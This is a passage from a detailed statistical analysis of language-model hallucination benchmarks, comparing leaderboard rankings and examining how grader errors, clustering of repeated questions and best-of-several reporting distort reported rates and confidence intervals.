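The rankings agree only in part. The easiest way to check is to follow models that appear in more than one benchmark. A fourth set of results helps, from a second Vectara leaderboard called FaithJudge. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, it covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Its grader is a language model that sees examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The FaithJudge rates below come from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), and most of the HHEM rates from CodingFleet:

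| Model | RIKER fabrication rate | FACTS score (higher is better) | HHEM rate | FaithJudge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 74.2% | – | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 69.9% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.6% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 69.0% | 13.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 45.6% | – | 11.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | – | 43.1% | 20.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| Grok 3 | – | – | 5.8% | 15.3% |
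| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | – | 4.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.4% | – | – | 20.7% |

FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge rank models fairly similarly. Both put the two Gemini 2.5 models well ahead of GPT-4.1, and the two Geminis score almost the same on FaithJudge. FACTS Grounding and HHEM also both rank Grok 4 Fast below Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the best models on FACTS Grounding, did not make the top 25 in Vectara's new ranking.

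HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* also placed GPT-5 at the top when it ranked 37 models on a combination of factual accuracy and consistency with the context. The thinking version came first, and the version that automatically adjusts how much it thinks came second.

The RIKER and HHEM results differ much more. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated answers to 42% of RIKER's probe questions but had one of the lowest hallucination rates for summaries. IBM's Granite 4 ranked near the top of Vectara's new ranking, while the three Granite 4.0 models in RIKER had fabrication rates of 43% to 78%. The GLM and MiniMax families did best in RIKER, yet GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.7 hallucinated in about one summary in ten. Roig tested older versions of both, so the comparison is rough. The pattern is plausible, though, because a model that sticks closely to the text and always tries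 to answer would write faithful summaries and fail the probe questions.

The two Vectara leaderboards rank their three shared models in opposite orders. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest hallucination rate when HHEM is the grader, followed by Grok 3 and then DeepSeek-R1, but R1 has the lowest rate and Llama the highest under FaithJudge. This could be a coincidence, since two unrelated rankings of three models would be opposites one time in six. The two results for R1 may come from different versions of the model. The leaderboards also use different tasks and documents, so the difference in grader may account for only part of the reversal.

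## How much of the variation could come from the grading?

If a grader is more accurate on one group of answers than on another, its errors could produce a gap of about eight points between them, even if both groups have the same hallucination rate. That is two thirds of the gap between the shortest and longest sources in TRIVIA+. A grader that is equally inaccurate on both groups makes real gaps look smaller but can't create one.

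The hallucination rates in the TRIVIA+ breakdowns are based on votes by human annotators, so any grading errors in them are human. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboards use language models or trained detectors for grading, and these also make mistakes.

### Misses and false alarms

A grader can pass a hallucinated answer or flag a faithful one. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of faithful answers that it passes. Together they determine the rate it reports:

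observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on TRIVIA+. Its recall was 0.821, and its precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, was 0.601. They don't give its specificity, but we can work it out. Suppose 350 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. The judge flags 287 of these, which make up 60.1% of everything it flags, so it flags 478 answers in total. The other 191 are false alarms, or 29% of the 650 faithful answers, so its specificity is about 0.71. The judge would therefore report a hallucination rate of 48% when the true rate is 35%.

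With the same judge, the measured hallucination rate would be 29% for a model that never hallucinates and 82% for one that always does. That range spans 53 points instead of 100, so a gap between two groups would shrink to about 53% of its real size. The 12-point gap between short and long sources in TRIVIA+ would appear as six or seven points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether a judge overestimates or underestimates the hallucination rate depends on the true rate. The reported rate is too high when hallucinations are rare, because there are many faithful answers to flag by mistake, and too low when they are common, because missed hallucinations then outnumber false alarms. For the TRIVIA+ judge, the two errors cancel out at a true rate of about 62%.

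### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the TRIVIA+ judge, this is (0.478 + 0.706 − 1) / (0.821 + 0.706 − 1), or 0.35. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers have people label a sample of the answers and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

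Those estimates have to be accurate. Dividing by 0.527 nearly doubles any error in the observed rate, and errors in the other two numbers also matter. Estimating the judge's specificity at 0.76 instead of 0.71 raises the corrected rate from 35% to 41%. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones and accepts 30% of the answers in the test. For this judge, getting the 95% confidence interval under ten points wide takes about 200 human-labelled answers, even with an unlimited number of answers graded by the judge.

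The correction can also give impossible results. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), which is about medical tests, points out that the corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. Applying the TRIVIA+ judge's figures to a leaderboard rate of 10% would give a corrected rate of −37%. This suggests that the leaderboard's grader raises far fewer false alarms on its own texts, and that error rates measured on one benchmark don't carry over to another.

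The formula also doesn't help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case among AI agents that handle transactions, where the judge reported a rate of 0% for one batch. The true rate could not be given an upper limit without human labels.

### When the grader is better on one group

Suppose that models hallucinate on 20% of questions about short sources and 30% of those about long ones. On short sources, the grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of faithful answers. This invented example shows two ways in which it might get worse on long sources:

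| | Short sources | Long sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Reported, if the grader catches only 60% of hallucinations in answers about long sources | 22% | 21.5% | −0.5 points |
| Reported, if it wrongly flags 20% of faithful answers about long sources | 22% | 41% | +19 points |

More misses hide the effect of length, and more false alarms almost double its apparent size. Applying one correction to both groups wouldn't solve either problem, because it works only if the grader is equally accurate on both.

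Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption for different generating models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to exam-style questions, which came without a source text. The table shows sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a measure called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

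| Judge | Maths, Gemma 3 | Maths, Qwen 2.5 | Biology, Gemma 3 | Biology, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models in biology, one comparison came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. A judge's accuracy can therefore depend on the subject and on which model wrote the answer, two of the three factors by which hallucination benchmarks break down their rates.

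### Detectors on longer sources

All six detectors that Chen and colleagues broke down by length scored lowest on sources of more than 5,000 characters. They report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Claude judge's F1 was 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 on those over 5,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that all the detectors degrade sharply on long sources.

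For this judge, the conclusion doesn't follow. F1 depends on how common hallucinations are as well as on how good the detector is. Where hallucinations are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged answers, so precision drops, and F1 drops with it. In TRIVIA+, the hallucination rate is 40% for the shortest sources and 28% for the longest. We can calculate what F1 would be if a detector kept the same sensitivity and specificity at every length:

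| F1 | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge, published | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Claude judge, if equally accurate at every length | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral model, published | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral model, if equally accurate at every length | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

(This assumes that the 645 test answers have the same hallucination rates by length as the whole dataset.)

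Because the longest group has a lower hallucination rate than the shortest, the judge's F1 should be 0.09 lower there even if length didn't affect the judge, and this matches the observed fall. The fine-tuned Mistral model's score fell by 0.22, more than twice what the lower hallucination rate explains. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data. All these figures are rough, since the longest group contains only about 200 answers and 55 hallucinations if the test set has the usual mix of lengths.

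Some detectors can't handle long sources. Chen and colleagues also ran ReDeEP, which looks for signs of hallucination inside a language model while it processes the text. It ran out of graphics card memory on between 14% and 22% of the test answers. Those answers got a default score of 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether they contain hallucinations.

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) tested longer texts in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*. They took expert summaries of book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens and had GPT-4o add or rewrite a sentence in about half of the summaries so that those summaries no longer matched the chapter. The small model GPT-4o-mini then judged each summary. It caught 79% of the altered summaries but also flagged nearly two thirds of the unaltered ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of altered and unaltered summaries it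 classified correctly, was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 67%.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because nobody confirmed that the original summaries were free of unsupported statements. Liu and colleagues thought it too costly to have people check them against whole chapters. They also didn't compare different lengths, so the low scores could come from the task instead of the length.

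### The same hallucination rate, graded at two lengths

*LongNovel* (2026) compares passages of different lengths. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The passages run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, so even the shortest are longer than most sources in TRIVIA+. Some of the errors occurred naturally, and language models inserted others.

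The first four columns of figures below are the published results. The last two are calculated from them, and show what each judge would report if the true hallucination rate were 20% at both lengths:

| Judge | Sensitivity, 16,000 tokens | Sensitivity, 100,000 | Specificity, 16,000 | Specificity, 100,000 | Reported rate, 16,000 | Reported rate, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% | 36% | 93% | 98% | 17% | 9% |
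| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 75% | 68% | 76% | 66% | 34% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 77% | 78% | 80% | 70% | 31% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 27% | 29% |

The choice of judge could make the hallucination rate appear to change with source length when it does not. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rate would appear to halve for longer sources, while with GPT-5.2 or Claude it would appear to rise by seven or eight points. DeepSeek-v4-flash would come closest to showing no change, but its rates would still be too high at both lengths.

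There are only 50 hallucinated and 50 faithful summaries at 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-v3's drop in sensitivity is too large to be chance, but the lower specificity of Claude and GPT-5.2 could be. The passages also differ between lengths, and longer passages come with longer summaries, which give a judge more to check. So the table doesn't isolate the effect of length on the judges, but it does show that a judge needs testing at each length before anyone uses it to compare lengths.

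The layout of the prompt also affects grading accuracy. Claude's balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 68% when the summary came after the novel and 40% when it came before. Some errors are also harder to detect than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the events put in the wrong order. A domain where models mostly get figures wrong could therefore look worse than one where they mostly get the order of events wrong, because the judge detects more of the errors.

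### How often people are wrong

A single TRIVIA+ annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two such annotators who agreed on a yes-or-no question would be right 92% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that annotators sometimes made mistakes for the same reasons.

Chen and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for items with three independent votes. Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

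kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose the votes were either "faithful" or "hallucinated", with 35% hallucinated. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 54.5% of the time, so a kappa of 0.46 would mean that pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this level of agreement fair to good.

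Majority voting removes many of the errors. Three annotators who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority in about 87% of cases, if their errors are independent. The real figure could be higher, because Chen and colleagues dropped the weakest annotators, or lower, because annotators share some mistakes.

Even a 13% error rate would matter for the domain breakdown. If the final labels were wrong for 13% of hallucinated answers and 13% of correct ones, CovidQA's published rate of 14% would correspond to a true rate of about 2%, while DROP's would stay at 50%, so the true gap would be larger than the published one. But the error rate is unlikely to be the same for every dataset. To check an answer from DROP, an annotator may have to repeat the counting or subtraction that the model got wrong, and can make the same mistake.

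Human error could explain why the longest sources have the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that long sources made the annotators' work harder, though they don't report accuracy or agreement by length. An annotator can confirm that a claim has support by finding one passage, but has to read the whole source to confirm that it has none. The annotators saw quotes or highlighted text from the article, with a warning that these might leave out important information. Someone who relied on them too much could easily miss a decisive sentence elsewhere in the article.

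Annotators who miss the relevant sentence in a long source would usually raise the measured hallucination rate. If the sentence supports the answer, they will probably choose "Not Mentioned", which counts as a hallucination. If it contradicts the answer, they will probably choose the same label, and the answer is still correctly counted as a hallucination. The rate falls only if annotators accept a plausible answer without finding support for it, or mistake a similar passage for support. To turn a true rate of 40% into the 28% reported for long sources, they would have had to accept about 30% of the hallucinated answers there and never mark a supported answer as hallucinated. That is possible, but DROP's short passages are a simpler explanation for the drop.

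Short texts are also hard to grade. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues built a tool that highlights sentences in the passage that are similar to a chosen part of the summary, because modern models paraphrase so freely that searching for the same words often finds nothing.

### Hard cases and unfamiliar text

The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on FaithBench had a balanced accuracy of 58%, little better than guessing. But FaithBench contains only passages with summaries on which several popular detectors had disagreed. A detector's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on ordinary text, and the detectors used to choose the passages may look worse than they are.

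*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tests detectors on four datasets of summaries. GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77%. On FaithBench alone, with the borderline cases removed, the best detector reached 69%.

FaithJudge, the method behind Vectara's second leaderboard, raised this to 84%. It caught 322 of 396 clear hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 faithful summaries. The labelled examples that guide its judge come from other summaries of the same article, so the method works only for articles that people have already annotated.

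FaithJudge also passed 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was an unsupported but harmless addition. This may partly explain why Vectara's two leaderboards differ on DeepSeek-R1, which often makes such additions.

Huang and Lane (2026) found a further weakness in trained detectors, which tended to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. The study compared seven detection methods on six kinds of task in *SHAM-Bench*, which combines existing sets of human-labelled text. One trained detector, PsiloQA, learned from data in which 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, and it flagged far too much where hallucinations were rare. Another, trained on the *RAGTruth* collection, did very well on new text from that collection but flagged too little elsewhere.

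If a detector flags too little in text unlike its training data, an unfamiliar subject could appear to have a low hallucination rate. This is a concern for any leaderboard that breaks down a trained detector's results by domain. An open version of HHEM, Vectara's detector, was also trained partly on *RAGTruth*. GPT-5-mini, which received instructions but no special training, had the most even scores across the six tasks.

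### Judges from the same family

A judge might also favour answers from its own model family, perhaps because their wording resembles its own or because it makes the same mistakes. For answers based on a source, the studies described here provide only indirect evidence on whether this happens.

Fiedler's biology results include a judge and a generating model from the same family, Gemma 4 and Gemma 3. Gemma 4 was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, but so was Mistral Large, which is from a different family, so the family link is unlikely to be the main reason. However, Youden's J is a poor test of favouritism, because a lenient judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two changes can cancel out in the score.

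There is clearer evidence that similar graders share errors. Chen and colleagues scored their detectors against both human labels and labels from a language-model judge. The Claude judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's, so anyone who validated it only against another model's labels would have overestimated its accuracy. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 rose much less, from 0.66 to 0.71.

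The same problem affects a result from Huang and Lane. Their detector, GPT-5-mini, completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 stretches of text that people had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4, which is from the same model family as the detector, classified 64% of those misses as errors in the human labels. If those classifications are right, about one in six of the human marks was wrong, but Huang and Lane warn that no experts checked them.

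Averaging several judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias. With three judges, as in the original FACTS Grounding, a six-point bias in one moves the average by two points. But those judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If each scored its own company's models too high by the same amount, models from all three companies would have an equal advantage over other models.

### Scoring by program

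RIKER scores answers with a program that compares them with a key and never reads the source, so a longer source can't make the program overlook evidence. This is a good reason to trust the direction of RIKER's results. The jump in GLM 4.6's fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens, for example, can't have come from a judge missing evidence in a long text.

Length can still affect the scoring by changing the format of the answers. In *LongNovel*, Llama-3.1-8B had to read a passage and score how faithful a summary was. At 64,000 tokens it never produced a usable score, and instead repeated itself or wrote a new summary. A grading program that requires a fixed format could count such failures as wrong answers, although the model hasn't necessarily invented anything.

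The bigger drawback of grading by program is that it makes the benchmark less realistic. A program needs questions with short, known answers and documents whose facts are all on record. It can check that an answer gives the right dates for the Battle of Gettysburg, but it won't catch an unsupported casualty figure in the next sentence unless somebody has written a rule for it. Real contracts and medical articles don't come with a complete list of the facts they contain.

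For real documents, researchers can instead use human labels on a sample from every group to correct each group's rate separately. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each generating model before applying the same correction to several models, and the same reasoning applies to lengths and domains. Labelling every group is expensive, since 200 labels per group for three lengths and three models would require 1,800 human-labelled answers, more than half as many as TRIVIA+ contains.

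## What do the confidence intervals cover, and what do they leave out?

The published confidence intervals cover only the luck of which questions ended up in a test, and most of them assume that no two answers have anything in common. They leave out the effects of asking one question several times, reporting only each model's best result, and changing documents or software between studies. These omissions can be larger than the differences of interest. Ten models took two versions of the RIKER test at 32,000 tokens, and their fabrication rates differed by an average of seven points between the two. (Confounding and grading errors are also outside the intervals.)

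### The Wilson interval

Chen and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 14.4% for CovidQA, which is 20 of 139 answers. For an observed rate *p* and *n* answers, the textbook 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 8.6% to 20.2%, but the published interval is 9.5% to 21.2%. Chen and colleagues don't name their method. The Wilson interval reproduces their figures exactly. With *z* = 1.96, its two limits are

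[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 20 out of 139, the middle of the interval is 15.3% and the margin is 5.8 points.

The textbook formula assumes that the observed rate is the true one and calculates how much samples would vary around it. Wilson's method instead includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. The two differ most when errors are rare. In Roig's first study, GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing in 88 answers to probe questions at 32,000 tokens, which Roig called "perfect hallucination resistance". The textbook interval for that result is 0% to 0%, while Wilson's is 0% to 4.2%. A larger test in the same study put the model's rate at 2.1%.

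Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence interval formulas in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For CovidQA, the two are almost identical.

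Even a large benchmark can have the same problem, because its subgroups can be small. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers, but splitting them by five domains, three lengths and three models gives 45 combinations, with an average of 72 answers each. CovidQA has about 15 per combination.

### Testing a difference

To compare two groups, we need an interval for the difference between their rates:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

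In TRIVIA+, the gap between the shortest and longest sources is 12.2 points, with an interval of 7.9 to 16.5, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap between the shortest and middle groups is 3.4 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 7.5. That interval includes both zero and a gap of seven points, so the result doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

People often skip this calculation and check only whether the two groups' intervals overlap, which can be misleading. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%, each plus or minus 2.3 points. The intervals overlap slightly (47.7–52.3% and 43.3–47.9%), but the 4.4-point difference is larger than its 3.3-point margin. That margin is √(2.3² + 2.3²), which is less than the sum of the two margins because both scores are unlikely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions.

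Even 3.3 is probably too wide, because both models answered the same prompts. If the test happened to include unusually hard prompts, both scores would suffer and the difference would change little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question. If *a* and *b* are the two margins and *r* is the correlation between the models' results, the margin for the difference is

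√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*abr*)

If two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between their scores falls from 3.3 to 2.3 points. That could decide whether GPT-4.1's 2.5-point lead over Grok 4 Fast is statistically significant. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation, but it requires each model's result on every question, which leaderboards rarely publish.

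### Answers that share a question

Suppose three models answer the same badly worded question and all three get it wrong. A benchmark records three hallucinations, but most of what they show is that one question was bad. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The design effect is 1 when the answers are independent (ρ = 0) and *m* when every answer to a question has the same result (ρ = 1). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

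For example, TRIVIA+ has 1,339 answers to DROP questions. If there were three answers per question and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.6. The 1,339 answers would then give about as much precision as 837 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 2.7 to 3.4 points.

Questions about the same passage also tend to succeed or fail together. Miller measured how much this widens the margin of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published figures:

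| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | True margin ÷ naive margin | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| School reading tests (RACE-H) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Maths problems in several languages (MGSM) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.28 |

(The last column assumes equal groups. Passages with unequal numbers of questions would make the real ρ somewhat lower.)

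DROP has the largest correction of the three, and it supplies 42% of the answers in TRIVIA+. The correction should be smaller in TRIVIA+, because its sample probably has fewer questions per passage, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many passages or distinct questions they used. Whatever its cause, the gap between the shortest and longest sources is probably real, because it would remain distinguishable from chance unless the design effect were above 8.

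Reported margins are often too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations underestimate their standard errors by 40% to 60%, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported. The usual remedy is to compute the margin from whole groups, with a formula like Miller's or by repeatedly resampling whole questions. Neither method is reliable for very small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions.

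### How many probe questions did RIKER ask?

In both RIKER studies, each model answered every question eight times, so clustering matters a great deal. Roig doesn't say how many probe questions the second study used, but the published percentages reveal it. A rate of 1.19% is 12 out of 1,008 answers, or 126 questions asked eight times. If 126 is right, the other rates at that length should also be whole numbers of answers out of 1,008, and nearly all of them are:

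| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred probe questions | 126 | 180 | 233 |
| Answers in eight runs | 1,008 | 1,440 | 1,864 |
| Models whose lowest rate fits | 32 of 35 | 26 of 26 | 11 of 11 |

The three exceptions are all Llama models, perhaps because a few of their answers were missing.

Clustering matters for the headline near-tripling of GLM 4.5's fabrication rate, from 1.19% to 3.19%. These are its intervals under two extreme assumptions:

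| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers are independent | 0.7–2.1% | 2.4–4.2% | 0.9 to 3.1 points |
| The same questions fail in every run | 0.3–5.0% | 1.4–6.9% | −1.2 to 5.2 points |

If all answers are independent, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If failures repeat on the same questions, it could easily be chance, because the 12 failures at 32,000 tokens might come from only two questions. The answers probably fall between these two cases, and the interval for the difference includes zero once ρ exceeds about 0.31.

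In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, which makes ρ one third, just above the threshold. Fabrications by a very good model may be even more concentrated, with most questions never producing one and a few producing them often. The near-tripling is therefore not established. Anyone with the raw answers could settle this by counting how many different questions the failures came from.

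Miller's case also shows that repeating questions adds little precision. Asking each question eight times cuts the variance by 58%, and no amount of repetition could cut it by more than 67%. Eight runs of 126 questions are therefore about as precise as one run of 300 questions, even though they produce 1,008 answers.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. It can make a model's answers more repeatable, but Miller shows that it may also push borderline questions to one extreme or the other, so the result depends more on which questions are in the test. Even at temperature zero, results can differ between servers of the same type. Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the probe questions on one of Roig's Nvidia servers and 21.6% on another.

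The biggest changes in RIKER have intervals that exclude zero even under the strictest assumption, which counts eight runs of a question as a single answer. Under that assumption, GLM 4.6's rise between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens has an interval of 48 to 64 points. The intervals for GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Coder 480B and both versions of Qwen3 235B also exclude zero, while those for the other six models that ran at both lengths include it.

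### The lowest of several results

Roig reported each model's result at its best combination of temperature and hardware, so GLM 4.5's 1.19% is also the lowest of several results. Reporting the lowest is a reasonable way to estimate how good a model can be, but it makes the rate look lower than it is, because chance would make one result lower than the others even if the settings had no effect.

If a model's true fabrication rate were 25% at every setting, the standard error with 1,008 independent answers would be about 1.4 percentage points. Each model has an average of five settings per context length, and the lowest of five results would typically be 1.6 points too low. All the settings use the same questions, so the bias is smaller if failures repeat on the same ones. The bias matters most for very low rates. For GLM 4.5, the difference between the lowest rate and the rate at the most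 accurate setting is seven answers out of 1,008.

GLM 4.5 was also the best of 35 models, and selecting the best model adds to the bias because its result probably reflects some luck as well as ability. One remedy is to choose the setting and the best model using half of the questions, then report the rate on the other half.

Making many comparisons causes a similar problem. Each test at the 95% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With 11 independent tests, one for each model that ran at 200,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Under the strictest assumption about repeated failures, only the rises for GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 remain statistically significant after this correction. The three Qwen results may well be real, but the evidence for each is weaker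 than it appears from its interval alone.

Counting how many models got worse can also be misleading. Nineteen of 26 models fabricated more at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but all 26 answered the same 126 questions at the shorter length and the same 180 at the longer one. If the second set happened to be harder, most of the models would get worse together, even if length had no effect. The probability of a split at least this uneven is only about 3% if each model is treated as a separate coin toss, but that calculation ignores the shared questions.

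### The two RIKER studies disagree

At a nominal length of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of probe questions in Roig's first study and 7.0% in the second, though both studies used the same method.

Roig suspected that the first result came from having too few questions, and the small number of questions explains much of the gap. About a tenth of the test's 110 questions were probes, and the percentages are consistent with 11 probe questions run eight times each. The confidence interval would be 31% to 51% if all 88 answers were independent, but it widens to 18% to 68% if we treat only the 11 questions as independent.

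Roig then retested ten models with four new sets of 150 probe questions. Qwen3 Next's rate was between 18% and 22% on each set and 19.9% overall. The overall rate is outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one, which illustrates why repeated runs shouldn't count as extra questions.

The text of the study says this retest used 128,000-token sources, but a table lists it under 32,000. The token count supports the table, because 2.64 billion tokens for 96,000 answers is about 27,500 each. The retest can therefore be compared directly with the second study at 32,000 tokens:

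| Fabrication rate | First study, retest (600 questions) | Second study, lowest rate (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B (lower precision) | 16.5% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 19.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0% | 41.7% |
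| Granite 4.0 H Small | 54.5% | 43.1% |

The small number of questions can't explain the remaining 13-point gap for Qwen3 Next. Even if each question is counted only once, the intervals don't overlap, at 17% to 23% for the retest and 4% to 13% for the second study. Choosing the best setting probably explains only a small part of the gap. The second study's questions can't simply have been easier either, since three models did worse on them.

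The software that ran the models may be responsible. With the older software on AMD servers, DeepSeek V3.1's rate in the second study was 14.4%, much closer to its 17.3% in the retest. Signal65 supplied AMD servers for the first study, so Qwen3 Next may have run on similar older software there. Roig doesn't report which software version the first study used, so this is a guess.

The mix of probe questions could also have changed. Some ask about non-existent names and others about missing details. A model might handle one kind much better than the other, but Roig publishes neither the mix nor separate rates. The documents were also new. In the first study, four models' overall accuracy varied by 1.5 to 6.1 points across four document collections generated in the same way, but Roig doesn't give fabrication rates for each collection.

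The average disagreement in the table is seven points, while the median rise between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in the second study was just under four points. Some of the disagreement would cancel when we compare two lengths within one study, because the software is usually the same. But each length in RIKER has its own documents and questions, and the disagreement they cause would not cancel. A researcher could measure it by generating several collections at each length and seeing how much the rates vary between them.

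### A design that separates length, domain and model

To separate the three factors, a benchmark should ask every model the same questions at every length within every domain. A program could generate the documents and the answer key, as in RIKER. The shortest source would contain the documents needed to answer the question or show that it has no answer. Longer sources would add documents of the same kind, and the program would place the evidence at random positions. Eliav followed part of this plan by repeating twenty questions, but used only one invented world and did not vary the position of the evidence.

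No question can belong to two domains, so comparisons between domains would still use different questions, matched by type.

The researcher could then fit a regression, which estimates all the effects together. If *P* is the probability of a hallucination, a suitable model is

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = constant + model + length + domain + (model × length) + (model × domain) + (length × domain) + question

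The terms in brackets are interactions. The model × length term, for example, shows whether longer sources affect some models more than others. The question term accounts for some questions being hard for every model, so the analysis doesn't treat answers to the same question as independent. If several questions share a document, the analysis also needs a document term.

The regression models the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100% but affects what counts as an interaction. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 30% to 46%. The regression treats these as the same effect, although the first increase is 4.5 percentage points and the second is 16. Researchers should therefore convert the results back into percentages before claiming that length matters more in one domain than in another.

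### How many questions would it take?

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the 95% level, the number of questions is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller uses this formula to find that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. That example contains a slip, because it uses a variance of 1/9 where its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730.

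These are estimates for detecting a difference between 20% and 25%:

| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Two groups with different questions, one answer each | 1,090 per group |
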